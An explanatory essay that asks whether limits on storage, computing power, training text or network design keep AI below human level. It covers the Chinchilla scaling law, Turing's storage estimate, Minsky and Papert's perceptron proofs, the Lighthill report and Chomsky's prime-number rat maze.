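# Whether limits on memory, computing power, training data or architecture keep AI below human level

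## What a resource ceiling is and what counts as human level

Since the first electronic computers, people have argued that some finite resource will keep machines below human performance. They have pointed to storage, computing power, text to learn from, working memory and the design of the network. Other arguments start from animals, whose minds have limits that no training removes. All these arguments share the idea of a ceiling, a level of performance that a system cannot pass however much of its other inputs anyone adds. A binding limit, by contrast, holds performance down now, so relaxing it would raise performance. For a student who writes slowly in a timed exam, writing speed is a binding limit because a keyboard will improve her mark, while full marks are a ceiling because no keyboard will take her past them.

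### How a language model is trained and run

Most of the recent arguments concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called parameters. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. A language model processes text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. It works by taking a sequence of tokens and assigning a probability to every token that might come next.

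Training sets the parameters, which start out as random numbers. A training program feeds the network text, compares its predicted probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts each parameter very slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers refine the network with selected examples and rewards for good answers, such as correct mathematics.

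The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers. A common rule of thumb puts this total at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule. The paper's model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

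Inference means running the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. The model produces one token, the program adds it to the text, and the lengthened text becomes the next input. The context window is the maximum amount of text that can affect the next token. A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, which uses more computing power at inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and this extra computing, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger training runs.

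Developers also wrap the model in ordinary code that calls tools, keeps notes and feeds results back in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. A limit on the model alone need not limit the model and harness together. For example, a model that is poor at long multiplication can use the harness to call a calculator.

### The scaling law and its floor

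A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the best-known one this form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to over 400 training runs.

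The term A/N^a measures how much worse a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts than an ideal predictor would. The term B/D^b measures the additional error from learning from a finite sample of text in a finite number of steps. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. If an exponent is one third, halving its term requires eight times as large an N or D.

If D stays fixed while N grows without end, the loss falls towards E + B/D^b and no further. The amount of training text therefore sets a ceiling that more text can raise but a larger model cannot. Within limits, one resource can also make up for another, which is called substitution. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla used the same computing power with a quarter of the parameters and more than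 four times the text, and it did better on a large range of tests. The field had been building ever larger networks, but a shortage of training text was, to a great extent, limiting their performance.

E is the loss that remains when both penalties are gone. Hoffmann and colleagues say that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is the uncertainty about what comes next given the text so far. After the words "my sister's name is", no predictor can do better than spread its probability over possible names. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats this entropy as a property of the text alone and notes that taking more of the preceding text into account never increases it.

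E measures the noise that remains when prediction is as good as it can be, and it puts no bound on the skill needed to predict that well. A predictor whose loss had fallen to E would give every continuation its true probability, including the next line of a proof or the next move in an annotated chess game.

People's prediction error is far above the floor. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants guess random web text one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. Participants were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant, and the seven people who played for around five hours did no better than the rest. The comparison was somewhat unfair to participants because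 they had not studied how tokens split words, and the gap shrank considerably on whole-word tokens. Still, all the participants could presumably write a sensible letter, which GPT-Neo-125M could not do reliably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' advantage may come partly from stored knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly. Prediction error is related to ability but does not measure it directly, so a model with a low loss may still be below human level, and a floor under the loss does not establish a ceiling on ability.

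The floor is also an estimate that nobody has observed directly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got 1.82 for E where Hoffmann and colleagues had 1.69. The original fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), working in other units, puts the floor at 0.593 bits per byte, 7% below the 0.638 of the best public model it measured. Both figures are for 512 bytes of context, less than a page, and a longer context may lower the floor. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) warns more generally that such fitted end points depend on which runs go into the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on larger runs than those used in the fit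 and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a reliability ceiling that depends on the task rather than on the model's resources. The ceiling is I(X;Y)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the desired output Y that the input X removes. It is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification (counting any program that does the job as correct). It is lower for a poem meant to suit a stranger's taste, and making the model larger doesn't help because the request lacks the necessary information. The model can get some of that information if it can look things up or ask. The proof assumes only that the model works from the input, so the same bound should apply to a person who has only the request. In practice, people face this limit less often because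 they tend to know more about whoever is asking.

### Any machine, one method, or supply up to a date

The claim that AI cannot reach human level because it lacks X can mean at least three things, and different evidence would settle each one.

A resource ceiling can be a claim about all possible machines. Such a claim needs a proof or a law of physics to support it, and a proof applies only as far as its definitions match the world. For example, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a system that is accurate and that people trust cannot be a human-level reasoner, under strict definitions of all three terms.

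A ceiling can be a real limit on one method without limiting AI as a whole. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* attributes certain planning failures to the way models learn to predict the next token, and explicitly not to the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use. If that is right, the remedy is a different training objective. The paper also cites arguments that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable when the training text includes each intermediate step.

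Or it can be a claim about supply, such as that there will not be enough text, chips or electricity by a certain year. These claims are the easiest to check because they include numbers and dates. They also go out of date, since a shortage that limits AI in one decade may not limit it in the next.

Writers slide from one claim to another, usually towards the stronger. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence*, kept them apart in 2019. They judged that the best artificial systems of the time fell dramatically short of many animals in general intelligence, and left it open whether the existing methods needed new ideas or just bigger networks and more computing power. They also saw no reason why artificial general intelligence should be impossible in principle, given that biology has produced so many examples of general intelligence. (Artificial general intelligence,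 or AGI, is the usual name for a system with broad abilities like a person's, though its definitions vary as much as those of "human level".)

### What "human level" means

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like from human-level intelligence, terms that people often use interchangeably. Human-like intelligence works by processes comparable to ours, whereas human-level intelligence achieves comparable results by any process. An argument that transformers do not think as people do therefore concerns whether they are human-like, and it needs a further step to show that they fall short of human level.

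Even with attainment as the standard, somebody has to choose the tasks. One option is to use the tests that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines human level as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides it into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage. The paper leaves out physical skill and calls its target "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI, because the scale does not measure know-how that employers pay for.

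Surveys of researchers have more often asked about work, and the forecasts depend heavily on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast in a 2016 survey gave even odds by 2061 for machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the same survey gave even odds for full automation of labour only after 122 years. It is hard to see how machines could do every task more cheaply and yet take almost 80 years longer to be able to do every job. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set a lower bar, asking about machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

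The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, set a much higher standard in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and estimated that this will happen in 2050 if it does. By definition, about nine in ten professionals fall short of this standard in their own occupation, and nobody meets it in all of them. A resource limit could therefore keep machines below this standard for decades while they match ordinary people at nearly everything.

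*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), which proves an impossibility theorem about trusted systems, uses a different and even stricter standard, requiring the machine to do at least as well as people on every instance of a task. A system that beat everyone on a million problems but missed one that a person could provably solve would not count as human level, so the theorem does not apply to it.

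*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human level" because people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools that "a human" is no fixed reference point. The objection is fair when "human level" comes without further detail, but much weaker once someone names the tasks and the people. Even then, a single level cannot describe current systems, because their abilities are uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

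### Four questions for a ceiling argument

How much of the resource does the stated task require? How much is available now, or will be by a given date? What can make up for a shortage? Would the same reasoning imply that humans, whose resources are also limited, cannot do the task?

An argument that a resource limit keeps AI below human level needs to establish how much of the resource the task requires, a step that is easy to skip. Even if a machine has less of a resource than a brain, the task may not need as much as the brain has. People are proof that a brain's worth of computing is enough for whatever people do, at least for a system organised like a brain, though estimates of that amount differ widely. A figure for supply is informative only when compared with a figure for the requirement. If the requirement exceeds today's supply but the supply is growing, the argument becomes a forecast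 of a delay whose length depends on the rate of growth.

Substitution is harder to judge, because one resource can replace another only up to a point. Chinchilla made up for fewer parameters with more text. Developers can also spend computing power on synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or a program instead of people. But under the scaling law, extra parameters can't fully make up for too little text. If E + B/D^b exceeds the loss that a task requires, no number of parameters will reach that loss with the same amount of text. Reaching it will take more data, better data or a different method.

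*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects a common definition of AGI, human-level or better performance across a wide range of tasks, arguing that no system with finite resources could meet it. It also argues that human cognition is not general either. If so, finite resources explain why nothing is good at everything, but they give no reason to expect machines to do worse than people. Shevlin and colleagues list low memory among our biological limits, and point out that pen and paper extended it far enough for complicated arithmetic. A comparison that allows people a notebook should therefore allow a machine its harness, unless there is a reason to treat them differently.

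Other arguments start from a difference between people and models, so pointing out that people are finite too does not answer them. For example, people go on learning through their working lives, while a finished model's parameters stay fixed, and a child learns to speak from far less language than a model trains on. The strength of these arguments depends on how large the difference is, whether performance on the stated tasks depends on it, and what it would take to make up for it in another way.

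## Three early claims about limits: Turing on storage, perceptrons and the Lighthill report

### Turing's estimate of storage

The mathematician Alan Turing was one of the first people to give a figure for how much of a resource a human-level task requires. His task was the imitation game, now called the Turing test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Human level here means conversing well enough to escape detection when the interrogator may ask about anything from sonnets to chess.

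Turing collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, or showing as much variety of behaviour as a man. He thought that people who made these objections were generalising from the machines they had seen, and that many of those machines' limitations came from their very small storage. He wrote that the complaint about variety was "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity".

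Turing defined storage capacity as the logarithm, to base two, of the number of distinct states a machine can be in. A wheel that clicks through three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 binary digits, which is too little for a varied conversation however cleverly it is used. The computer then running at Manchester had about 165,000. In an earlier lecture, which KubeDojo's *Chapter 10* describes, Turing had compared the roughly 200,000 digits planned for another machine to the memory of a minnow. Storage therefore limited what the machines of the day could do, but he expected engineers to increase it.

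Turing cited estimates that the brain could store between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, and inclined to the lower ones. He guessed that most of this held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹, at least against a blind man. He gave the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* twice that figure. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with 10⁹ digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

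By 2000 an ordinary home computer had more storage than that, but no program could meet Turing's standard of being taken for the human at least 30% of the time. Convincing results took about another 25 years. In five-minute tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, when the models were told to adopt a human persona.

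That version of Llama has 405 billion parameters. In a common format that uses 16 binary digits for each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. That was enough for one system, but a better-designed one might need far less. GPT-Neo-125M, the small model from the token-guessing experiment, takes up about 2 × 10⁹ digits in the same format, twice the storage Turing thought sufficient, and cannot reliably write a sensible letter. His estimate looks much too low for the present method, although nobody has shown that a program of that size couldn't play the game.

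Turing also thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster. At two operations per parameter, Llama needs about 810 billion operations for each token. A machine doing a thousand operations a second would take more than 25 years to produce one token.

Turing was more successful in judging what the task required besides storage. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could just about write 10⁹ digits in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested instead building a machine that could learn like a child, and then educating it. A rough estimate of a requirement can show that existing machines are far too small, as Turing's correctly did, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine of the estimated size will be enough.

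### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early learning machine, in the 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights after mistakes, and a theorem guarantees that training will eventually find weights that work for a task if any exist. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) asked for which tasks such weights exist, a question they had not found addressed in the large literature on perceptrons.

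Exclusive-or does not. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer should be yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give no, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give yes, so a > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give yes, so b > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give no, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions, however long the training.

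Minsky and Papert then considered perceptrons with a first stage of detectors, each responding to some of the points in a picture. The perceptron takes a weighted vote of these detectors. The order of a task is the smallest k for which detectors that each respond to at most k points are enough. Exclusive-or has order 2. Deciding whether a figure is convex has order at most 3, because a detector can check whether two points are in the figure but their midpoint is not.

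Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, is much harder. Shuffling the points never changes the answer, so Minsky and Papert could average the weights over all possible shufflings and the perceptron would still compute parity. After averaging, the vote depends only on the number of black points, and it is a polynomial in that number of degree at most k. To get parity right, the polynomial must switch sides of the threshold each time the number of black points rises by one. With n points in the picture, it must cross the threshold n times, but a polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times. So k must be at least n, which means at least one detector must cover the entire picture.

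In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) gave a similar argument about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each detector covers only a small area and a long figure is in two pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves the figure in two. Each change on its own must therefore raise the vote above the threshold. No detector is wide enough to respond to both ends, so the two increases add up, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both ends redrawn as connected. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs. Limiting the number of points per detector instead of the area doesn't help. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, some detectors would have to respond to many hundreds of points.

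Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves exclusive-or. The hidden unit, h, is 1 when the two inputs add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The output unit is 1 when the sum of the inputs minus 2h is above 0. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), that total is 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output is correct in all four cases.

The same approach works for parity, and the 1967 paper contains the necessary formula. One hidden unit detects whether at least one point is black, the next whether at least two are, and so on up to n. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs gives 1 if the number of black points is odd and 0 if it is even. Each unit receives input from the whole picture, as the theorem requires, so the network computes parity without contradicting anything Minsky and Papert proved.

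In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train hidden units. When the output is wrong, the perceptron's learning rule can correct the weights leading into the output unit, but it cannot identify which hidden unit caused the error. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, solves this problem. It replaces the sudden jump at each threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight makes a tiny change in the output. It then works backwards from the error, one layer at a time, calculating how much each weight contributed, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Developers train language models this way today. Back-propagation is not generally guaranteed to find the right weights, but in practice it often finds good ones.

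Minsky and Papert had expected little from networks with more layers. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, because in the fuller passage on Quotewise they present the question as an important research problem and allow that their judgment might be rejected. But their book did encourage a more pessimistic reading. Papert (1988) later wrote that people had taken the book as proof that neural networks were dead, that it had demonstrated much less, and that what it suggested was misleading.

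The book also reported that perceptrons usually worked well on very simple problems, got rapidly worse on harder ones, and improved little with size. Experience with perceptrons supported this, but the finding was a poor guide to networks with trained hidden layers, as the gains from scaling language models show. A correct theorem about one design, such as a transformer of fixed depth, will always hold for that design, but it doesn't apply to designs that break its assumptions.

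### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Most AI researchers around 1970 were writing programs that searched for solutions by following explicit rules. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of their work, which he wrote after two months of reading and correspondence. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his review and several replies.

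Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger. If a robot planning how to stack blocks has ten possible moves at every step, there are a thousand plans of three steps, ten billion of ten steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. A program that checks a million plans a second can check all the ten-step plans in under three hours, but the twenty-step plans would take about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

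Now suppose the program uses a rule of thumb, called a heuristic, to discard all but the two most promising moves at each step. That leaves about a million twenty-step plans, which it can check in a second. The heuristic may discard the best plan, but it makes the search feasible.

Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and the rules they used to evaluate positions came entirely from human players. A much-admired program by Terry Winograd could converse about coloured blocks on a table top, but Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider subject. His account of the methods of 1972 was largely right.

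The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were meant to reduce it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go, but he conceded that no solution was in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics. That problem mattered because if all heuristics had to come from people, programs would only be as general as the knowledge people had time to put in.

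Chess programs surpassed human players without completely overcoming the combinatorial explosion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using largely hand-made heuristics and hardware that examined some 200 million positions a second. Each further move of look-ahead still took far more computation, but the machine could search deeply enough to win. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting from only the rules, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Neither machine could search every line of play to the end of the game, and the number of possible lines still grows as steeply with each move.

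Lighthill was also pessimistic about three tasks that an ordinary phone can now do. He wrote that recognising handwriting by machine appeared "completely out of reach", that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech was wasted, and that the outlook for machine translation was poor.

Lighthill's central forecast was more accurate. He thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learn and can handle a large body of knowledge in the 20th century, and he declined to speculate about the 21st. Scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. McCarthy bet £250 that chess programs would improve sufficiently by 1978, and lost. The report damaged confidence in British AI research for almost a decade, yet Lighthill was closer to the truth on timing than the enthusiasts were. He correctly identified what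 one family of methods lacked, but knowing that was not enough to predict when, or whether, someone would supply it.

### Past claims as evidence about new ones

*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) discusses the Lighthill report alongside the present debate over whether AI is a real technological leap or a financial bubble. The three early cases don't support the argument that today's limits will be overcome because people who announced limits before were wrong. The perceptron theorems are still true, Lighthill's forecast for the 20th century held, and Turing, who was arguing against limits, probably underestimated the storage needed.

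These claims are also a biased sample, since they are famous partly because later events seemed to prove them wrong. A limit that holds usually goes into engineering textbooks and isn't remembered as a prediction. To find out how often such claims fail, we would need to collect all those made in a given period, however they turned out, and count the failures. The collection should also include optimistic forecasts, many of which failed too.

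Turing warned against this sort of induction in the same passage where he discussed storage. He thought human affairs were poor material for it unless one had looked very widely, and he gave the example of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He was criticising people who concluded from a few feeble machines that all machines must be feeble. Someone who concludes from a few mistaken sceptics that all sceptics are mistaken is reasoning in the same way.

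Even a reliable estimate of how often such claims fail would be weak evidence about any particular one, because people overcame each of these early limits in a specific way. Engineers built larger stores, researchers used back-propagation to train hidden units, and programs learned heuristics that nobody had written for them. Anyone who expects a shortage of training text or electricity to be overcome too should explain what will make up for it and how much of that will be available.

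## Rats in a prime-number maze: the argument from animal minds

Engineers could give a computer more storage, and researchers could give a network hidden units, but the linguist Noam Chomsky uses rats to illustrate a mental limit that no amount of training removes. Rats can learn to run complicated mazes, but Chomsky (2014) says in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that they cannot learn one that depends on prime numbers, because "they simply lack the relevant concept in their cognitive repertoire". He expects human minds to have limits of the same kind.

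In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a conversation between the two linguists, Chomsky gives the rule of the maze as "turn right at every prime number". A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, so the rat should turn right at the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 11th branches, and so on.

### A thought experiment about rats

Chomsky presents the rats' failure as an observed fact, but he cites no experiment in the talk or the conversation, so the maze appears to be a thought experiment. He is very probably right that rats would fail, though a real test would be hard to design and even harder to interpret.

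A rat could solve an unchanging maze without any idea of number by memorising what to do at each place. The psychologist Walter Hunter worked on this problem a century ago. Hunter (1930) found that even blind rats relied partly on features peculiar to each segment of a maze. He preferred what he called a temporal maze, in which the rat keeps returning to the same fork and only the order of its turns matters. In *The Temporal Maze and Kinaesthetic Sensory Processes in the White Rat*, he had earlier given rats rules such as going twice to the right and then twice to the left. A prime-number maze would need the same precaution. After training a rat on the first 13 choices, the experimenter would also have to test whether it turned right at the 17th and 19th but not at the 15th, because a memorised list of turns would not cover these new choices.

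Failure in the maze would be ambiguous too, because a person who understands primes might run it for hours without guessing the rule. Boing Boing's *are you smarter than a rat* (2015) describes a maze experiment in which people did no better than rats, and the researcher warned against concluding that the two species have similar cognitive abilities. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) cites dogs' poor results on some tests of keeping track of a hidden object as a case where the design of an experiment at first obscured an ability the animals had.

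Rats also have more sense of number than the example suggests. Suzuki and Kobayashi (2000), in *Numerical competence in rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, trained rats to enter the fourth box in a row of six or twelve. When they raised the number gradually, rats learned to pick the correct box even beyond the tenth. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that blocking one part of rats' brains disrupted their handling of number but left their sense of magnitude intact. Still, finding the eleventh box takes only something like counting. Recognising that 11 is prime requires seeing that eleven things can't be split into smaller equal groups of more than one, and none of these experiments tested for that.

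### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which are within the range of our cognitive capacities, and mysteries, which are not. The boundary depends on the species. A mystery for rats may be an easy problem for people, while ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways people can match only with instruments.

Chomsky argues by analogy with how bodies grow. The genes that make an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. He thinks the mind is similar, in that the structure that lets us understand some ideas also prevents us from understanding others. He calls this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

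The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a truth if it cannot form the concepts that the truth requires. His main example is consciousness. He thinks some ordinary natural property of the brain explains it, but people cannot discover that property. In his view, they can look for it only through introspection or perception, and both fail because introspection reveals only experiences, which cannot be perceived in the brain.

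The argument from animals, which Chomsky and McGinn share, can be written like this:

1. Rats have minds whose structure evolved and is largely inherited.
2. Because of that structure, there are truths that no rat can grasp, however much training it gets.
3. Humans also have minds whose structure evolved and is largely inherited.
4. So there are probably truths that no human can grasp, however much training he or she gets.

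The argument depends on the word "because" in premise 2, since the conclusion doesn't follow if rats fail for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, illustrates the point with an example where a good book has a red cover, which is hardly a reason to read another red book. He also thinks McGinn needs to conclude only that human closure is a serious possibility, which is a weaker claim than step 4. He compares McGinn's argument to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways.

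It is less obvious than Chomsky suggests that a mind's structure must limit what it can think. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any mind must have some built-in structure, and that there will therefore be thoughts it can't think. Smith, in *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology*, replied that a medium can have a definite structure and still represent anything. The size of a slate limits how much anyone can write on it, but not what they can write about. On this view, the comparison with limbs is misleading, because an arm can't also be a wing, while the same slate can hold either a poem or a proof.

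Some people, such as the physicist David Deutsch, think human understanding is unlimited. Chomsky replies that something infinite can still have limits. There are infinitely many English sentences, for example, and none of them is Greek. But you can say almost anything in English that you can say in Greek, so the example shows that an infinite system can leave things out, not that it leaves out any truths.

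Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that failing to find an answer intelligible is different from being unable to represent it. Chomsky's favourite case from the history of science fits this distinction. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet his theory of gravity predicts the motions of the planets. If human limits are like that, people may still be able to discover and use theories they never find intelligible.

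### Language and the questions animals cannot ask

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that people differ from other animals in a way that matters to the argument, because people can ask how the brain produces consciousness, while a rat can't even ask which numbers are prime.

Dennett argues that if people can in principle understand every English sentence, they can also understand whichever series of sentences best states the answer to a question. He borrows the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of all possible books, and says that one of its volumes must be the best short account of free will in plain English. Kriegel makes the stronger claim that understanding a question necessarily involves understanding its possible answers, so no one could pose a problem whose solution they could not understand.

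Dennett's library doesn't settle the matter, since the best account of free will in plain English might still be a bad one. Kriegel's claim overstates what it takes to ask a question. As Demircioglu points out, someone can ask about the property that physicists call space-time while knowing almost nothing about it. Many philosophers also believe that people can never know what it is like to be a bat, even though they don't think the question is hard to understand.

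Demircioglu's main reply, published in *Minds and Machines*, separates two reasons why an animal might be closed to something. Closure is linguistic if the animal would have to understand questions about the thing to grasp it. Dennett himself remarked that no hippopotamus could think that it was Tuesday, and it is hard to see how a creature without language could have the idea of a named day of the week. Closure is non-linguistic if understanding questions is irrelevant to grasping the thing. An animal without colour vision cannot see the difference between red and green, and learning to talk wouldn't change that. Language frees people only from linguistic closure, so if animals are also closed to some things for non-linguistic reasons, people may be too, however many questions they can ask.

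The reply keeps human closure possible, but it does little to defend the prime-number maze as an example. Primes seem more like Tuesdays than colours, because people learn about them through number words, counting and multiplication. If language gave people access to arithmetic, Dennett and Kriegel's objection still applies to Chomsky's best-known example.

### Casting the machine as the rat

Applied to AI, the analogy might be that machines are limited compared with people in the way rats are, so people understand some things that no amount of training could teach a machine. Human level here means being able to grasp, or at least use correctly, any concept that people can.

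The idea is older than computers. In a passage that Smith discusses, Descartes put animals and machines in the same category. He thought a machine might do some things better than people but would inevitably fail at others, because it would need a separate organ for each kind of action, whereas reason is "a universal instrument". This objection largely doesn't apply to general-purpose computers, since one machine can run any number of programs.

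*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) states the modern form of this point. A Turing-universal system can run any program, given enough time and memory. The Church-Turing thesis says, roughly, that such a system can carry out every step-by-step procedure. If the thesis is correct, nothing can extend the range of computations the system can express. A program of a few lines can test whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number above 1. A language model whose harness can run such a program could count the branches and get through Chomsky's maze.

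However, a computer that can run a program can't necessarily discover it. A new computer could run a program with human-level abilities, if one exists and fits in its memory, but somebody has to write that program or find a training process that produces it. Universality therefore rules out a limit on what computers can express, but leaves open whether any particular training method will produce human-level abilities.

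The analogy also works only if machines are fixed in the way that rats are. A trainer can change what a rat has learned but not the kind of brain it inherited, whereas developers can change a program's memory, training, tools and basic design. "Rat" also names a single species, while "AI" covers every program that anyone might build. The proper counterpart of "AI" is therefore "animals", and some animals, namely humans, understand prime numbers. Developers can redesign a network in months, far less than the tens of millions of years evolution took to produce the structural differences between rat and human brains.

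A single architecture is more like a species. Minsky and Papert proved a limit of this kind for the single-layer perceptron, but no one has proved one for rats and primes. Showing that a present-day design could never do something people can do would require a comparable proof, or failures that persist as developers vary the model's size, training and tools. A few failed tests would not be enough, for the same reason they weren't enough with dogs.

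People who compare machines with animals in debates about AI have often made a weaker claim. Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, said in 2017 that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. He was estimating how much progress remained, which did not imply any limit on what machines could achieve. *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* likewise uses animal abilities as levels for judging machines, and cautions that an animal's performance in an experiment does not show the limit of its intelligence.

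According to the blog post *Cognitive Capacity*, Chomsky used the maze in an interview with Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar, who host a machine-learning podcast, to illustrate the limits of human understanding, not of AI. His complaint about language models is almost the reverse, that they have too few limits to be like us. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected that such models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on artificially distorted versions of it. The models learned ordinary English more readily. This dispute is about whether models are human-like rather than whether they can reach human level.

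### Casting people as the rat

Other writers use animals to suggest that machines could surpass people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a possible intellect as far above ours in quality as ours is above a chimpanzee's or a dolphin's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), writes of the "gorilla problem": gorillas' survival now depends on a more intelligent species, and ours might come to depend on machines in the same way.

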